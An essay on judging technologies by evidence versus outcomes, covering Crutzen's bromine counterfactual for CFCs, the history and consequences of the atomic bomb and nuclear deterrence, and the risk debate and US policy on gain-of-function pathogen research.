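In his lecture for the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which he shared with Molina and Rowland, Crutzen asked what would have happened if the industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. The lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, notes that bromine destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. Bromine also doesn't need polar clouds to destroy ozone, because sunlight quickly breaks up the compounds that would otherwise lock it away. Crutzen thought the world would have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. He concluded that the world avoided this more by luck than by wisdom, since nobody before 1974 had considered what chlorine or bromine would do in the stratosphere.

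The danger was plausible, since companies did make bromine compounds of the same family, called halons, for fire extinguishers. They mostly chose chlorine for refrigerants and spray cans because it was cheap and worked well. But these reasons had nothing to do with ozone, and if bromine had been the cheaper element, its compounds would have passed the same careful tests on animals.

This is a clear case of moral luck, since Midgley would have been no more careless in the bromine world than he was in ours. Crutzen's argument counts against the results view as a way of judging people. It also makes the recovery of the ozone layer less reassuring, because the same amount of care could have ended in a catastrophe.

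### The invention, the spray cans or the delay

On the evidence view, the invention was right. Midgley's gas replaced refrigerants that were killing people, he and others tested it properly, and no chemist in 1930 could have checked for the harm it caused. The invention itself may also have made little difference, because somebody else would probably have found the same use for these compounds within some years. The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts had made them in the 1890s, and other companies wanted a safe refrigerant.

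On the results view, the verdict depends on how CFCs were used. World production of the two main CFCs rose from about 40,000 tonnes in 1950 to about 800,000 tonnes in 1974, and spray cans accounted for more than half of the 1974 total. As Pitt objects, spray cans release all their gas, and customers could have used a pump instead. If manufacturers had used CFCs only for cooling, the damage would have been much smaller and slower, and the benefit nearly as large.

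That does not make the companies that filled the first cans culpable. By the 1960s they had reason to ask where hundreds of thousands of tonnes of an almost indestructible gas were going, and they could have used Lovelock's detector to find out that it was staying in the air. DuPont did not call a meeting of manufacturers on the subject until 1972. But checking would probably not have revealed the danger, since Lovelock did check and saw no hazard. Until about 1970, few chemists understood that traces of a gas could destroy ozone.

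The years after 1974 are different, because people then had a specific warning, and more than half of all CFCs were made after it. Four years was a reasonable time for the United States to confirm the chemistry and ban CFCs in most spray cans. European governments had the same evidence and a cheap alternative, so even a small chance that Rowland and Molina were right justified a ban. Refrigeration is a harder case, since there was no good replacement in 1974 and the forecasts of harm kept changing. That uncertainty could excuse a delay in banning CFCs as refrigerants, but it was a poor reason to stop looking for a substitute. If DuPont's estimate of five years was right, companies that began serious work on replacements in 1976 could have had them on sale by about 1981, four years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

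## Nuclear fission: would the bomb have come anyway, and was the world better for it?

The makers of the atomic bomb, unlike the makers of CFCs, knew what harm it could do. Many of them justified the work by saying that Germany would otherwise get a bomb first, so fission is a good test of the inevitability view. That view holds up much better for the discovery of fission than for the bomb. Somebody would soon have discovered fission, but building a bomb by 1945 required the war, a great deal of money and timely persuasion.

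### The discovery

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and thought they had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might instead have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed this up. Hahn, Meitner and Strassmann spent years repeating and refining Fermi's work. In December 1938 Hahn and Strassmann found barium among the products, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium atoms.

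Other laboratories were also close to discovering fission. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, names the Joliot-Curies in Paris and the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. He quotes Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory and wrote soon after the war that his colleague Philip Abelson had been about to discover fission. Lawrence thought Berkeley would have found it "within a few weeks" if the Germans had kept their result secret. He was arguing against secrecy in science, so he had a reason to make the gap seem short. But several American laboratories repeated the experiment within days of hearing about it, so they had the equipment and skill.

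Hahn and Strassmann therefore probably brought the discovery forward by only weeks or months. But it could easily have come sooner if somebody had taken up Noddack's idea in 1934. Governments, including Hitler's, would then have had about five years to work on a bomb before the war began.

### A bomb by 1945

Each uranium nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons. If two of those neutrons each split another nucleus, the number of splitting nuclei doubles at every step, and about 80 doublings can split a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second. Most of the energy comes from the two pieces of each nucleus, which repel each other electrically and fly apart.

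A bomb is hard to make because only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bomb-maker has to separate it from the rest, or use a reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. Early in 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of pure uranium-235. The figure was too low, but their work led the British government to set up a committee, code-named MAUD. In July 1941 the committee reported that about 11 kilograms would make a bomb, and that the material might be ready by the end of 1943.

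Most popular histories begin instead with the letter that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Wellerstein thinks the letter changed little. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and the Uranium Committee he set up mostly produced reports. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely soon. Then the British sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood the MAUD findings. Oliphant won over Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and by late 1942 the United States had a full bomb project. In *Bomb parents wonder what they did wrong*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (2000) agrees that the Americans made no serious effort before Oliphant came.

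The bomb of 1945 was not inevitable. Wellerstein doubts that the United States would have had one to use that summer without the British push, though he warns that nobody can change one fact about the past and be sure of the result. Still, the case does well by the tests for counterfactuals, because it needs only a small change (a lost report or a less persistent visitor) and affects an event only four years later.

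Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter had been the one great mistake of his life, though the danger of a German bomb gave him some excuse. If Wellerstein is right, Einstein regretted an act that made little difference. The American government encouraged the belief that the letter had mattered. After the war, officials slipped it into many copies of the project's official history, and Wellerstein thinks they did so because few people would question a bomb that a famous pacifist had asked for.

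### A bomb at some later date

A twentieth century with no bomb at all is much harder to imagine. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all had scientists working on the idea during the war. The physics was public, and a state can't safely leave such a weapon to its rivals.

The date is less certain, because the American project also helped other countries. Stalin began a small programme after his spies reported on British and American work, and the first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely copied an American design. Klaus Fuchs had supplied many of the details while working with the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb. Without an American bomb to copy and to fear, the Soviet Union would probably have taken longer to build its own.

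In *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, on his blog Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias imagines a world in which Hitler never came to power. In that world, no government would have spent heavily on the fission experiments of 1938 and 1939. Laboratories would have built research reactors over a period of years, and weapons might eventually have followed from civilian work, as tanks followed from the car engine. The bomb project cost about $2 billion, most of it for the factories and reactors that made the explosive, and few governments would have paid that in peacetime for a weapon that might not work.

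Nobody knows whether the world would have been better off if the bomb had come later. If it had arrived in peacetime, governments might have had time to agree on controls. But they would have lacked the example of Hiroshima, and the first war in which anyone used nuclear weapons might have begun with hundreds of them. Both arguments are reasonable, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other.

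### What the builders knew in 1939, 1942 and 1944

In 1939 nobody knew whether a bomb was possible. Szilard and Einstein asked for research money, and the Uranium Committee's first grant was only $6,000. Since a German bomb might have decided the war, spending that much to find out more was clearly right. Rotblat mentions that the historian Silvan Schweber regretted that none of the great physicists tried to declare a moratorium on building nuclear weapons early that year. Szilard did ask colleagues abroad to keep their results secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published. A moratorium would also have depended on physicists in Germany, and nobody could have checked whether they were keeping to it.

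By the end of 1942, the Americans had the MAUD findings and were at war with Germany, which had started work on fission in 1939 and had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. The German army had already decided that a bomb could not be ready in time for the war, but the Allies did not know this. Judged by the evidence available at the time, the decision to build was right, although its main premise turned out to be false. Yglesias also accepts that the project looked like a good idea at the time, even though it did nothing to defeat Germany.

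The project's leaders did have a duty to try to find out what the Germans were doing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did not send investigators to Europe until the end of 1943. In November 1944 the investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

Rotblat had left Poland for Liverpool in 1939. According to The Independent, he recalled first trying to put the idea of a bomb out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease". He later joined the project because he feared a German bomb. Once he saw how much work the Americans needed to build one, he began to doubt that Germany could do it, but according to the biography *Joseph Rotblat* he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut.

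In *Rotblat Account*, from a 1985 article that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints in part, Rotblat describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then American allies, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. Rotblat wrote this four decades later and admitted that he might not have the exact words, but the story is believable because Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge.

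When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that it was mostly invented, but officials still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren describes him in *Retrospective* as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

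Rotblat later asked why others who had joined for the same reason did not leave too. The most common answer was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right and thought arguments about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral worries and were content to let others decide. The critic Eric Ross (2025), in *We're Still Living With the Decisions Made During the Trinity Tests*, adds that the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, discouraged discussion. Oppenheimer warned the physicist Robert Wilson that he would get into trouble for calling a meeting about the project's future, then attended and dominated it.

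By late 1944 the evidence no longer supported the original reason for building the bomb. That did not mean everyone should have left, because the war in the Pacific was still killing large numbers of people and a weapon that might end it was a serious reason to continue. But this was a new reason, and the people in charge never asked whether it was good enough. Rotblat was right to leave, given why he had joined. He did not claim to be wiser than his colleagues, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if the same situation arose again.

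### The decision to use it

In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists led by James Franck recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb, for example on a barren island, with international observers present. If Japan still refused to surrender, the government could consider using it with the world's knowledge. Oppenheimer and three Nobel laureates replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. According to Ross, only 15% of the Chicago scientists supported using the bomb the way Oppenheimer wanted.

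Wellerstein (2015), in *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings?*, shows that the United States had more options than bombing or invading Japan. The invasion was not due until November, and the United States expected at least one more bomb by the end of August and three or four more in September. It could therefore have tried a demonstration first and still bombed cities later. It could have waited for the Soviet Union to declare war on Japan, which President Truman expected to bring about Japan's defeat. It could also have left more than three days between the two bombings, because the Japanese high command barely had time to confirm what had destroyed Hiroshima.

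None of these options was sure to work, and people would have died during the delay. The easiest was to tell the Japanese that they could keep their emperor. American officials knew from decoded messages how much this mattered, and the War Department's planners wanted to include it in the surrender terms. Truman refused, and after the war the Allies let the emperor stay anyway. Nobody can say whether the offer would have brought an earlier surrender, but the United States would have given up little by making it, so leaving it out is hard to defend on the evidence of the time. Ross goes further and says the bomb's true target was Moscow. Wellerstein says only that Truman and his secretary of state may have hoped to end the war before the Soviets joined it.

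### Did the bomb keep the peace?

The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945. Einstein warned in 1946 of "unparalleled catastrophe", but Winston Churchill predicted in 1955 that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror". The political scientist John Mueller (2018) cites both predictions. He had argued thirty years earlier, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, that both views gave the bomb too much importance.

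The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who named the period the "long peace", thinks the bomb was partly responsible for it. In a passage that E-International Relations quotes, he argues that wars usually begin when leaders are optimistic about them, and that nuclear weapons made it hard for American or Soviet leaders to be optimistic. Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz, whom Mueller quotes, went further. They thought fear of nuclear escalation had made a war between the superpowers practically impossible.

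Mueller replies that the bomb could have prevented a war only if one would otherwise have happened, and he gives four reasons to doubt that it would have.

- The Second World War had killed about 50 million people, and no leader who remembered it wanted another.
- The United States and the Soviet Union were both satisfied with what they had won. The First World War was also terrible, but it left powers such as Germany and Japan wanting more territory.
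- Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest.
- Leaders on both sides believed that a small war could easily grow into a ruinous one, with or without nuclear weapons.

He also doubts that the Soviet Union would have invaded Western Europe if the United States had not had the bomb. American industry had sent the Soviets 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots during the war while also supplying its own forces, and Stalin judged countries by what they could produce. A successful invasion would have left him like Japan after Pearl Harbor, with new territory but no way to stop the United States from rearming.

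This argument is persuasive about Stalin, who had seen the trucks, but less so about leaders in the 1970s or 1980s, whose memories of the war were fading. Mueller's fourth reason also supports Gaddis's argument. The leaders who began both world wars expected them to be short, so a general fear of escalation had not been enough to stop them. Nuclear missiles make it much harder to hope for a short war with limited losses.

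The strategist Lawrence Freedman defends deterrence in Engelsberg Ideas' *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (2015). Critics such as Steven Pinker point out that Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons. Freedman answers that deterrence did not fail, because Britain did not realise it needed to deter Argentina and so had not tried. The relevant question is whether the weapons prevented some wars or kept them small. His evidence is suggestive. Russia has attacked Georgia and Ukraine, which are outside NATO, but has only made threatening noises towards Estonia, a member. Freedman does not think the peace will last for ever. Most of the limits that governments observed at the start of the Second World War, such as not bombing cities, had collapsed by its end.

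Graham Allison, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), credits the long peace to the international order that leaders built after 1945 to prevent a third world war, rather than to the bomb. The order, the weapons and the memory of the war all date from the same few years, so the timing of the peace cannot show which of them caused it.

### What the statistics can show

Some researchers doubt that there is a decline in war to explain. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of prediction methods, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found that large wars are so far apart that a few peaceful decades don't prove a decline. The review also quotes a nineteenth-century writer who was impressed that his country had gone nearly forty years without a war. Other researchers have found a decline, and *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) describes work on both sides.

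In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) used 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 to test whether the relative peace since 1940 could be due to chance. Large wars, which he defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated many histories in which the odds of a war starting, and of its reaching a given size, never changed. In 62% of them, there was a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The present pattern would have to last about another century before it could be clearly distinguished from chance.

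Clauset also estimates a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years is about 64%, so the long peace would not be surprising even if nuclear weapons had no effect. But his test needs another century to detect a halving of large wars, so it could easily miss a real change. Clauset accepts this and says only that the change cannot have been dramatic. He also studied all wars between states, whereas Gaddis's claim is about the superpowers, which never fought each other on a large scale.

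Other researchers have compared pairs of states with and without the bomb. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war was far less likely if both states had it, and that disputes and war were more likely if only one did. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, wrote that his estimate made war between two nuclear-armed states some 2.7 million times less likely. Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation*, traced the figure to a computational error. With better methods, they found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Small conflicts were more common when only one state had the bomb, apparently because states widen their ambitions after getting it. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their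 data and found the emboldening effect unreliable, but found that other states were less likely to start disputes with a nuclear-armed one.

These studies have little relevant data. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) lists 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states among the 14,566 pairs in its data, and some of the 44, such as Britain and France, are allies. Most of the other pairs, like Tanzania and Turkey, have no reason to fight, so they provide little evidence of what rivals would have done without the bomb.

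Bailo and Goldsmith built an imaginary India and Pakistan without nuclear weapons by taking a weighted average of other pairs of countries, mainly Egypt and Israel (56.5%) and Greece and Turkey (32.4%). These pairs had a similar history of conflict up to 1990 and never both had the bomb. After 1990 the real India and Pakistan fought much more than the imaginary pair. The same method showed no such rise for China and India, or for North Korea and the United States, though there were only four years of data on the last pair.

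Even in a well-documented conflict, it is hard to tell whether nuclear weapons deterred escalation. In 1999 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought a war at Kargil in Kashmir that killed over 1,000 people, and India chose not to cross the line dividing the two sides. Bailo and Goldsmith cite one scholar who attributes this restraint mainly to concern for world opinion and another who attributes it to Pakistan's bomb. CISAC's *Conditional restraint* also denies that Kargil was a case of nuclear deterrence. Francis Gavin writes in the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war.

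### Near misses

The weapons also created a risk of nuclear war, and on several occasions it came close enough to frighten the people involved.

| Date | What went wrong | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1962 | During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo. By one officer's account, its captain wanted to fire it | Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped to calm the captain |
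| 9 November 1979 | A training exercise made American warning computers show a mass Soviet attack | Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip made American displays show incoming missiles | The numbers kept changing, and the sensors again showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for five American missiles | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm |

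President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. Historians disagree about how close these four incidents came to war. In each one a check worked, and a false alarm would have led to war only after several more mistakes. But even if each incident had only a 2% chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one would have done so is about 8%.

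### Adding up the results

The bombs had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaign group, estimated in 1991 that fallout from atmospheric tests would cause 430,000 fatal cancers by 2000 and about 2.4 million in the long run. The estimate assumes that very small doses of radiation cause harm in proportion to their size, which nobody can check directly. Defenders of the bombings point to the deaths an invasion of Japan would have caused, with estimates ranging from hundreds of thousands to millions.

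Deterrence could outweigh all of these figures. Suppose, generously, that nuclear weapons removed the entire 36% chance of another world war in 80 years that Clauset's rate implies, and that such a war would have killed 50 million people. The weapons then saved 18 million lives on average. If a nuclear war would have killed 500 million, the weapons reduced expected deaths only if the chance of nuclear war over the 80 years was below 3.6%, or about 1 in 2,200 a year. If the four near misses were as dangerous as in the example above, their combined risk alone exceeded that limit.

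Because no nuclear war happened, someone who judges by actual results and believes in deterrence can say that the bomb has done more good than harm so far. That verdict depends on luck, and it is provisional because states still have the weapons and a nuclear war next year would reverse it. Someone who thinks Mueller is right has to count the bomb as a loss already, since it killed people and brought no real benefit. The evidence does not settle which of them is right, but it does support the narrower claim that keeping large arsenals ready to fire was a gamble few people would accept on the odds above.

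### Reactors and the military start

Nuclear power is easier to judge, because its alternatives are familiar. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that it had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that coal would otherwise have supplied almost all of the electricity, and that coal kills about 29 people per terawatt-hour, against about 3 for gas. If gas had replaced the reactors instead, the number of deaths prevented would be under 200,000.

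Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power caused about 4,900 deaths over the same period. Some estimates of the eventual death toll from the 1986 Chernobyl accident run to tens of thousands. Even so, reactors prevented more deaths than they caused, whether coal or gas would have replaced them. That judgment could change only if people would otherwise have used much less electricity or had another clean source, or if one blames civilian reactors for some of the spread of nuclear weapons.

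Nuclear reactors were probably coming anyway, but the type that became dominant was not inevitable. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that military needs determined it. The US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water because they were compact enough for submarines. When a civilian market opened, American companies already knew how to build them, and government support and early sales at a loss gave the design a lead. Each new plant added experience, so rival designs cooled by gas or heavy water fell further behind, even though they might have been better in the long run.

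Yglesias argues that nuclear power's military origins also damaged public support for it. The first large nuclear power station, Calder Hall in Britain, opened in 1956 mainly to make plutonium for bombs. The United States put one commission in charge of both weapons and power, so reactors were regulated separately from other power stations. Opponents of nuclear weapons also came to oppose reactors, especially in Germany. He thinks that without the war, reactors would have come later, but officials would have held them to the same safety standard as coal, and nuclear power would gradually have replaced coal.

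The argument is plausible about German politics but weak as a prediction, because it depends on many steps going right. Somebody would have had to pay for the first reactors without a military budget, and the plants that enrich uranium for most of today's reactors grew out of the bomb project. France is also a counterexample, because its nuclear programme began with plutonium for weapons, yet it later got most of its electricity from reactors.

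## Gain-of-function research: judging when the outcome is disputed

People judging gain-of-function research disagree about whether the worst harm has already happened, whereas the harm done by leaded petrol and CFCs is roughly known. Some think that an experiment of this kind started the COVID-19 pandemic, in which case the research has caused millions of deaths. If they are wrong, enhancing a pathogen is not known to have ever caused an epidemic.

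### A term that covers too much

Taken literally, "gain-of-function research" covers work on bacteria that make human insulin and on the flu viruses that vaccine makers adapt to grow in hens' eggs. Almost all such work is harmless. The dispute concerns the few experiments that could make a pathogen both deadly and easy to catch. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) think "gain of function" can mislead, so they prefer the narrower name in their title, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*.

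The breadth of the term has caused public confusion. In May 2021 Anthony Fauci, then director of the US government's infectious-disease institute, told the Senate that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Three years later NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told a House committee that it had, in the generic sense of the term. Fauci had meant only the dangerous kind that needed special review.

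The term "gain-of-function" covers both harmless and dangerous experiments, which distorts the argument about benefits. Defenders can list medicines that came from the harmless majority of the work, and opponents can describe the most dangerous experiments as if they were typical.

### From the bird-flu papers to the 2026 policy

The ferret experiments of 2011 caused alarm because H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but did not spread between humans. Researchers had submitted the papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and American officials asked a biosecurity advisory board what the journals should do. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how the board first recommended leaving out details that could help somebody misuse the work. In March 2012 it instead backed full publication of revised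 versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. By then the modified viruses already existed. In 2007 the board had recommended a review process for research open to misuse, but the government had not set one up.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Soon afterwards the US health department adopted its first rules for funding this work on H5N1. Two of the seven conditions were that no safer method could answer the same question and that the virus could have arisen naturally. Epstein calls the second condition the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. If a pathogen would almost certainly never have evolved naturally, the only likely source of the disease is the laboratory that builds the pathogen to prepare for it.

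In 2014, leading US government laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax instead of inactivated samples, contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. None of these incidents involved enhanced pathogens, but they showed that even the best laboratories made serious mistakes. In response, the government stopped funding experiments that October if it could reasonably expect them to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air.

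The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted rules requiring a panel above the funding agency to review certain proposals. The rules applied to work on enhanced pathogens that were likely both to spread uncontrollably and to cause serious illness. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) argued in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* that the government should publish these reviews before the work began. A wider policy followed in May 2024, which Epstein criticises for dropping the No Blue Sky principle.

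In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work and to write a new policy within 120 days. The policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for work the government calls dangerous and requires every applicant to declare in writing whether a project could fall under the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspensions last until the guidance and a new review body are both in place.

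*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy from 虎嗅网, reports that those suspensions cover 40 projects. About half of the projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter rules for more than a decade, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks its purpose is to frighten researchers away from studying infectious diseases altogether.

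### Two estimates of the same risk

In their 2014 paper, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated how many people one laboratory would kill on average in a year of work on a deadly, contagious flu virus. They multiplied three terms:

Expected deaths = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide × deaths in the pandemic

The first term was estimated from accident reports from American laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens. Workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of outbreaks that begin with one infected worker gave a 5–60% chance that the virus would escape control. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.01–0.1% that a laboratory will start a pandemic in a year of work.

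Past flu pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's people. A new virus that spread as widely would kill about 17 million people if it killed 1% of those infected, as a much weakened strain might, and about 1.6 billion if it killed 60%, as H5N1 appeared to. The paper gives 2 million and 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like an error, because the paper's final estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year fits 17 million.

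Lipsitch and Inglesby offered this as an illustration and gave reasons it might be too high or too low. Laboratories doing this work usually take extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the accident rate at level 3 look lower than it was.

Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two ferret teams, answered in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same accident reports but calculated that a worker in his Rotterdam laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. Even if the resulting pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, that rate would imply about one expected death every 24 years.

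The two estimates of the yearly chance of an escape differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Cuts the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus, and only ten people have access to his laboratory | About 14 times | The same accident reports, counted differently |
| Workers are vaccinated and would take antiviral drugs after any exposure | About 14 times | Studies of ordinary flu and bird flu |
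| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent accidents | 10 times | His assumption |
| Vaccinated and treated workers would give off less virus | 100 times | His assumption, informed by earlier studies |
| Quarantined workers would meet at most one person, where most adults would meet about 100 | 100 times | His assumption |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, so people would pass it on less easily | 2 times | His assumption |

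The four assumptions together account for a factor of 200,000. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) call the factor of 10 arbitrary and say no data support the quarantine figure. They estimate that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, far short of 100. They add that the accident reports already include many workers who had been vaccinated or treated, so counting those protections again makes the risk look too small.

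Fouchier's use of the record is also weak. These reports cover 2,044 laboratory-years without an infection, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15% a year, close to the 0.2% he rejected. Workers elsewhere have caught viruses in high-security laboratories, for example in Singapore, Russia and Taiwan.

Fouchier's most serious mistake is to multiply the effects of the safeguards as though they failed independently. Vaccination, drugs and quarantine all depend on someone noticing the exposure, and on the exposure happening in the laboratory that took the precautions. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless. If one infection in a hundred happens this way and meets no safeguard, the chance that an infection spreads is at least 1% of Lipsitch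 and Inglesby's figure, or 0.05–0.6%, which is 200 times Fouchier's estimate.

Fouchier was probably right that his laboratory was much safer than an average one, and the 60% death rate is a worst case. But his estimate of 33 billion years is not credible, because nobody knows any human institution well enough to be sure that its errors are that rare. The risk could be a hundred times below Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate and still be serious. A one-in-a-million chance each year of a pandemic that kills 17 million people amounts to 17 expected deaths for each year of work.

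### What the research was for

Fouchier also argued that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to begin in nature. That is true, but laboratory work adds to the natural risk, so the research should be judged by whether it reduces the natural danger by more than it adds. If a natural pandemic has a 3.3% chance of starting in any year and a laboratory adds 0.01%, the research has to cut expected deaths from that year's natural pandemics by 0.3% to offset the added risk. If the laboratory adds 0.1%, the research has to cut them by 3%. These figures assume that both kinds of pandemic would be equally deadly.

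Supporters expected two main practical benefits. Health officials could watch wild bird flu for the features that had let the laboratory viruses spread, and companies could prepare vaccines early. CDC scientists have said that such features helped them decide where to send teams. Critics answer that a feature can have different effects in different strains, that surveillance is too patchy to catch a new virus in time, and that companies seldom make a vaccine before the threat appears. When Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in 2014, nobody had identified a pandemic flu strain in advance.

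Critics also argued that the benefits were doubtful because ferret results might not apply to people. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall replied that the risks were then doubtful too. Lipsitch and Inglesby showed that this doubt weakens the case for the benefits more than it reduces the risk. If only a quarter of the viruses made in this way were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, which is still very large, but officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong strains three times out of four.

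Imperiale and Casadevall make a better argument about the knowledge gained. Before 2011 some experts doubted that H5N1 could ever spread between mammals, and Casadevall and colleagues say that only a gain-of-function experiment could prove it was possible. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept the proof but found no sign that it had changed governments' plans, and several countries were already stockpiling vaccine.

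Safer work might also have answered the practical questions. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appeal to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical research on human beings drawn up after the Second World War. Under the Code, researchers may put lives at risk only for benefits that outweigh the danger and that they cannot get more safely. The experiments should therefore be compared with what the same money would have achieved elsewhere, such as in better surveillance or a vaccine against all kinds of flu. The unforeseeable benefits of basic research, which supporters often cite, are no reason to prefer the dangerous kind, because the research that lost the money would have brought such benefits too.

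During the pause, the government paid a private company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Its April 2016 report did not settle the argument over the figures. The company found that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would happen, so it mainly compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural ones. It assessed the benefits qualitatively because the data were too poor to quantify them. A month later, the advisory board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review.

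### Selgelid's spectrum

NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*, from the philosopher Michael Selgelid (2016). He doubts that any calculation could decide the matter by itself. Even with perfect figures, people would have to agree on how much knowledge is worth compared with lives and how much risk to accept.

He proposes eight considerations:

- how important the research question is
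- whether the expected benefits are in proportion to the risks
- whether the researchers have reduced the risks as far as they reasonably can
- whether anyone could manage the remaining risks
- whether the benefits and burdens fall fairly
- whether the decision reflects the values of the public
- how good the evidence is
- whether other countries accept the work

An experiment can do better or worse on each criterion, so Selgelid places experiments on a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable. But under the 2013 rules, a project had to meet every condition.

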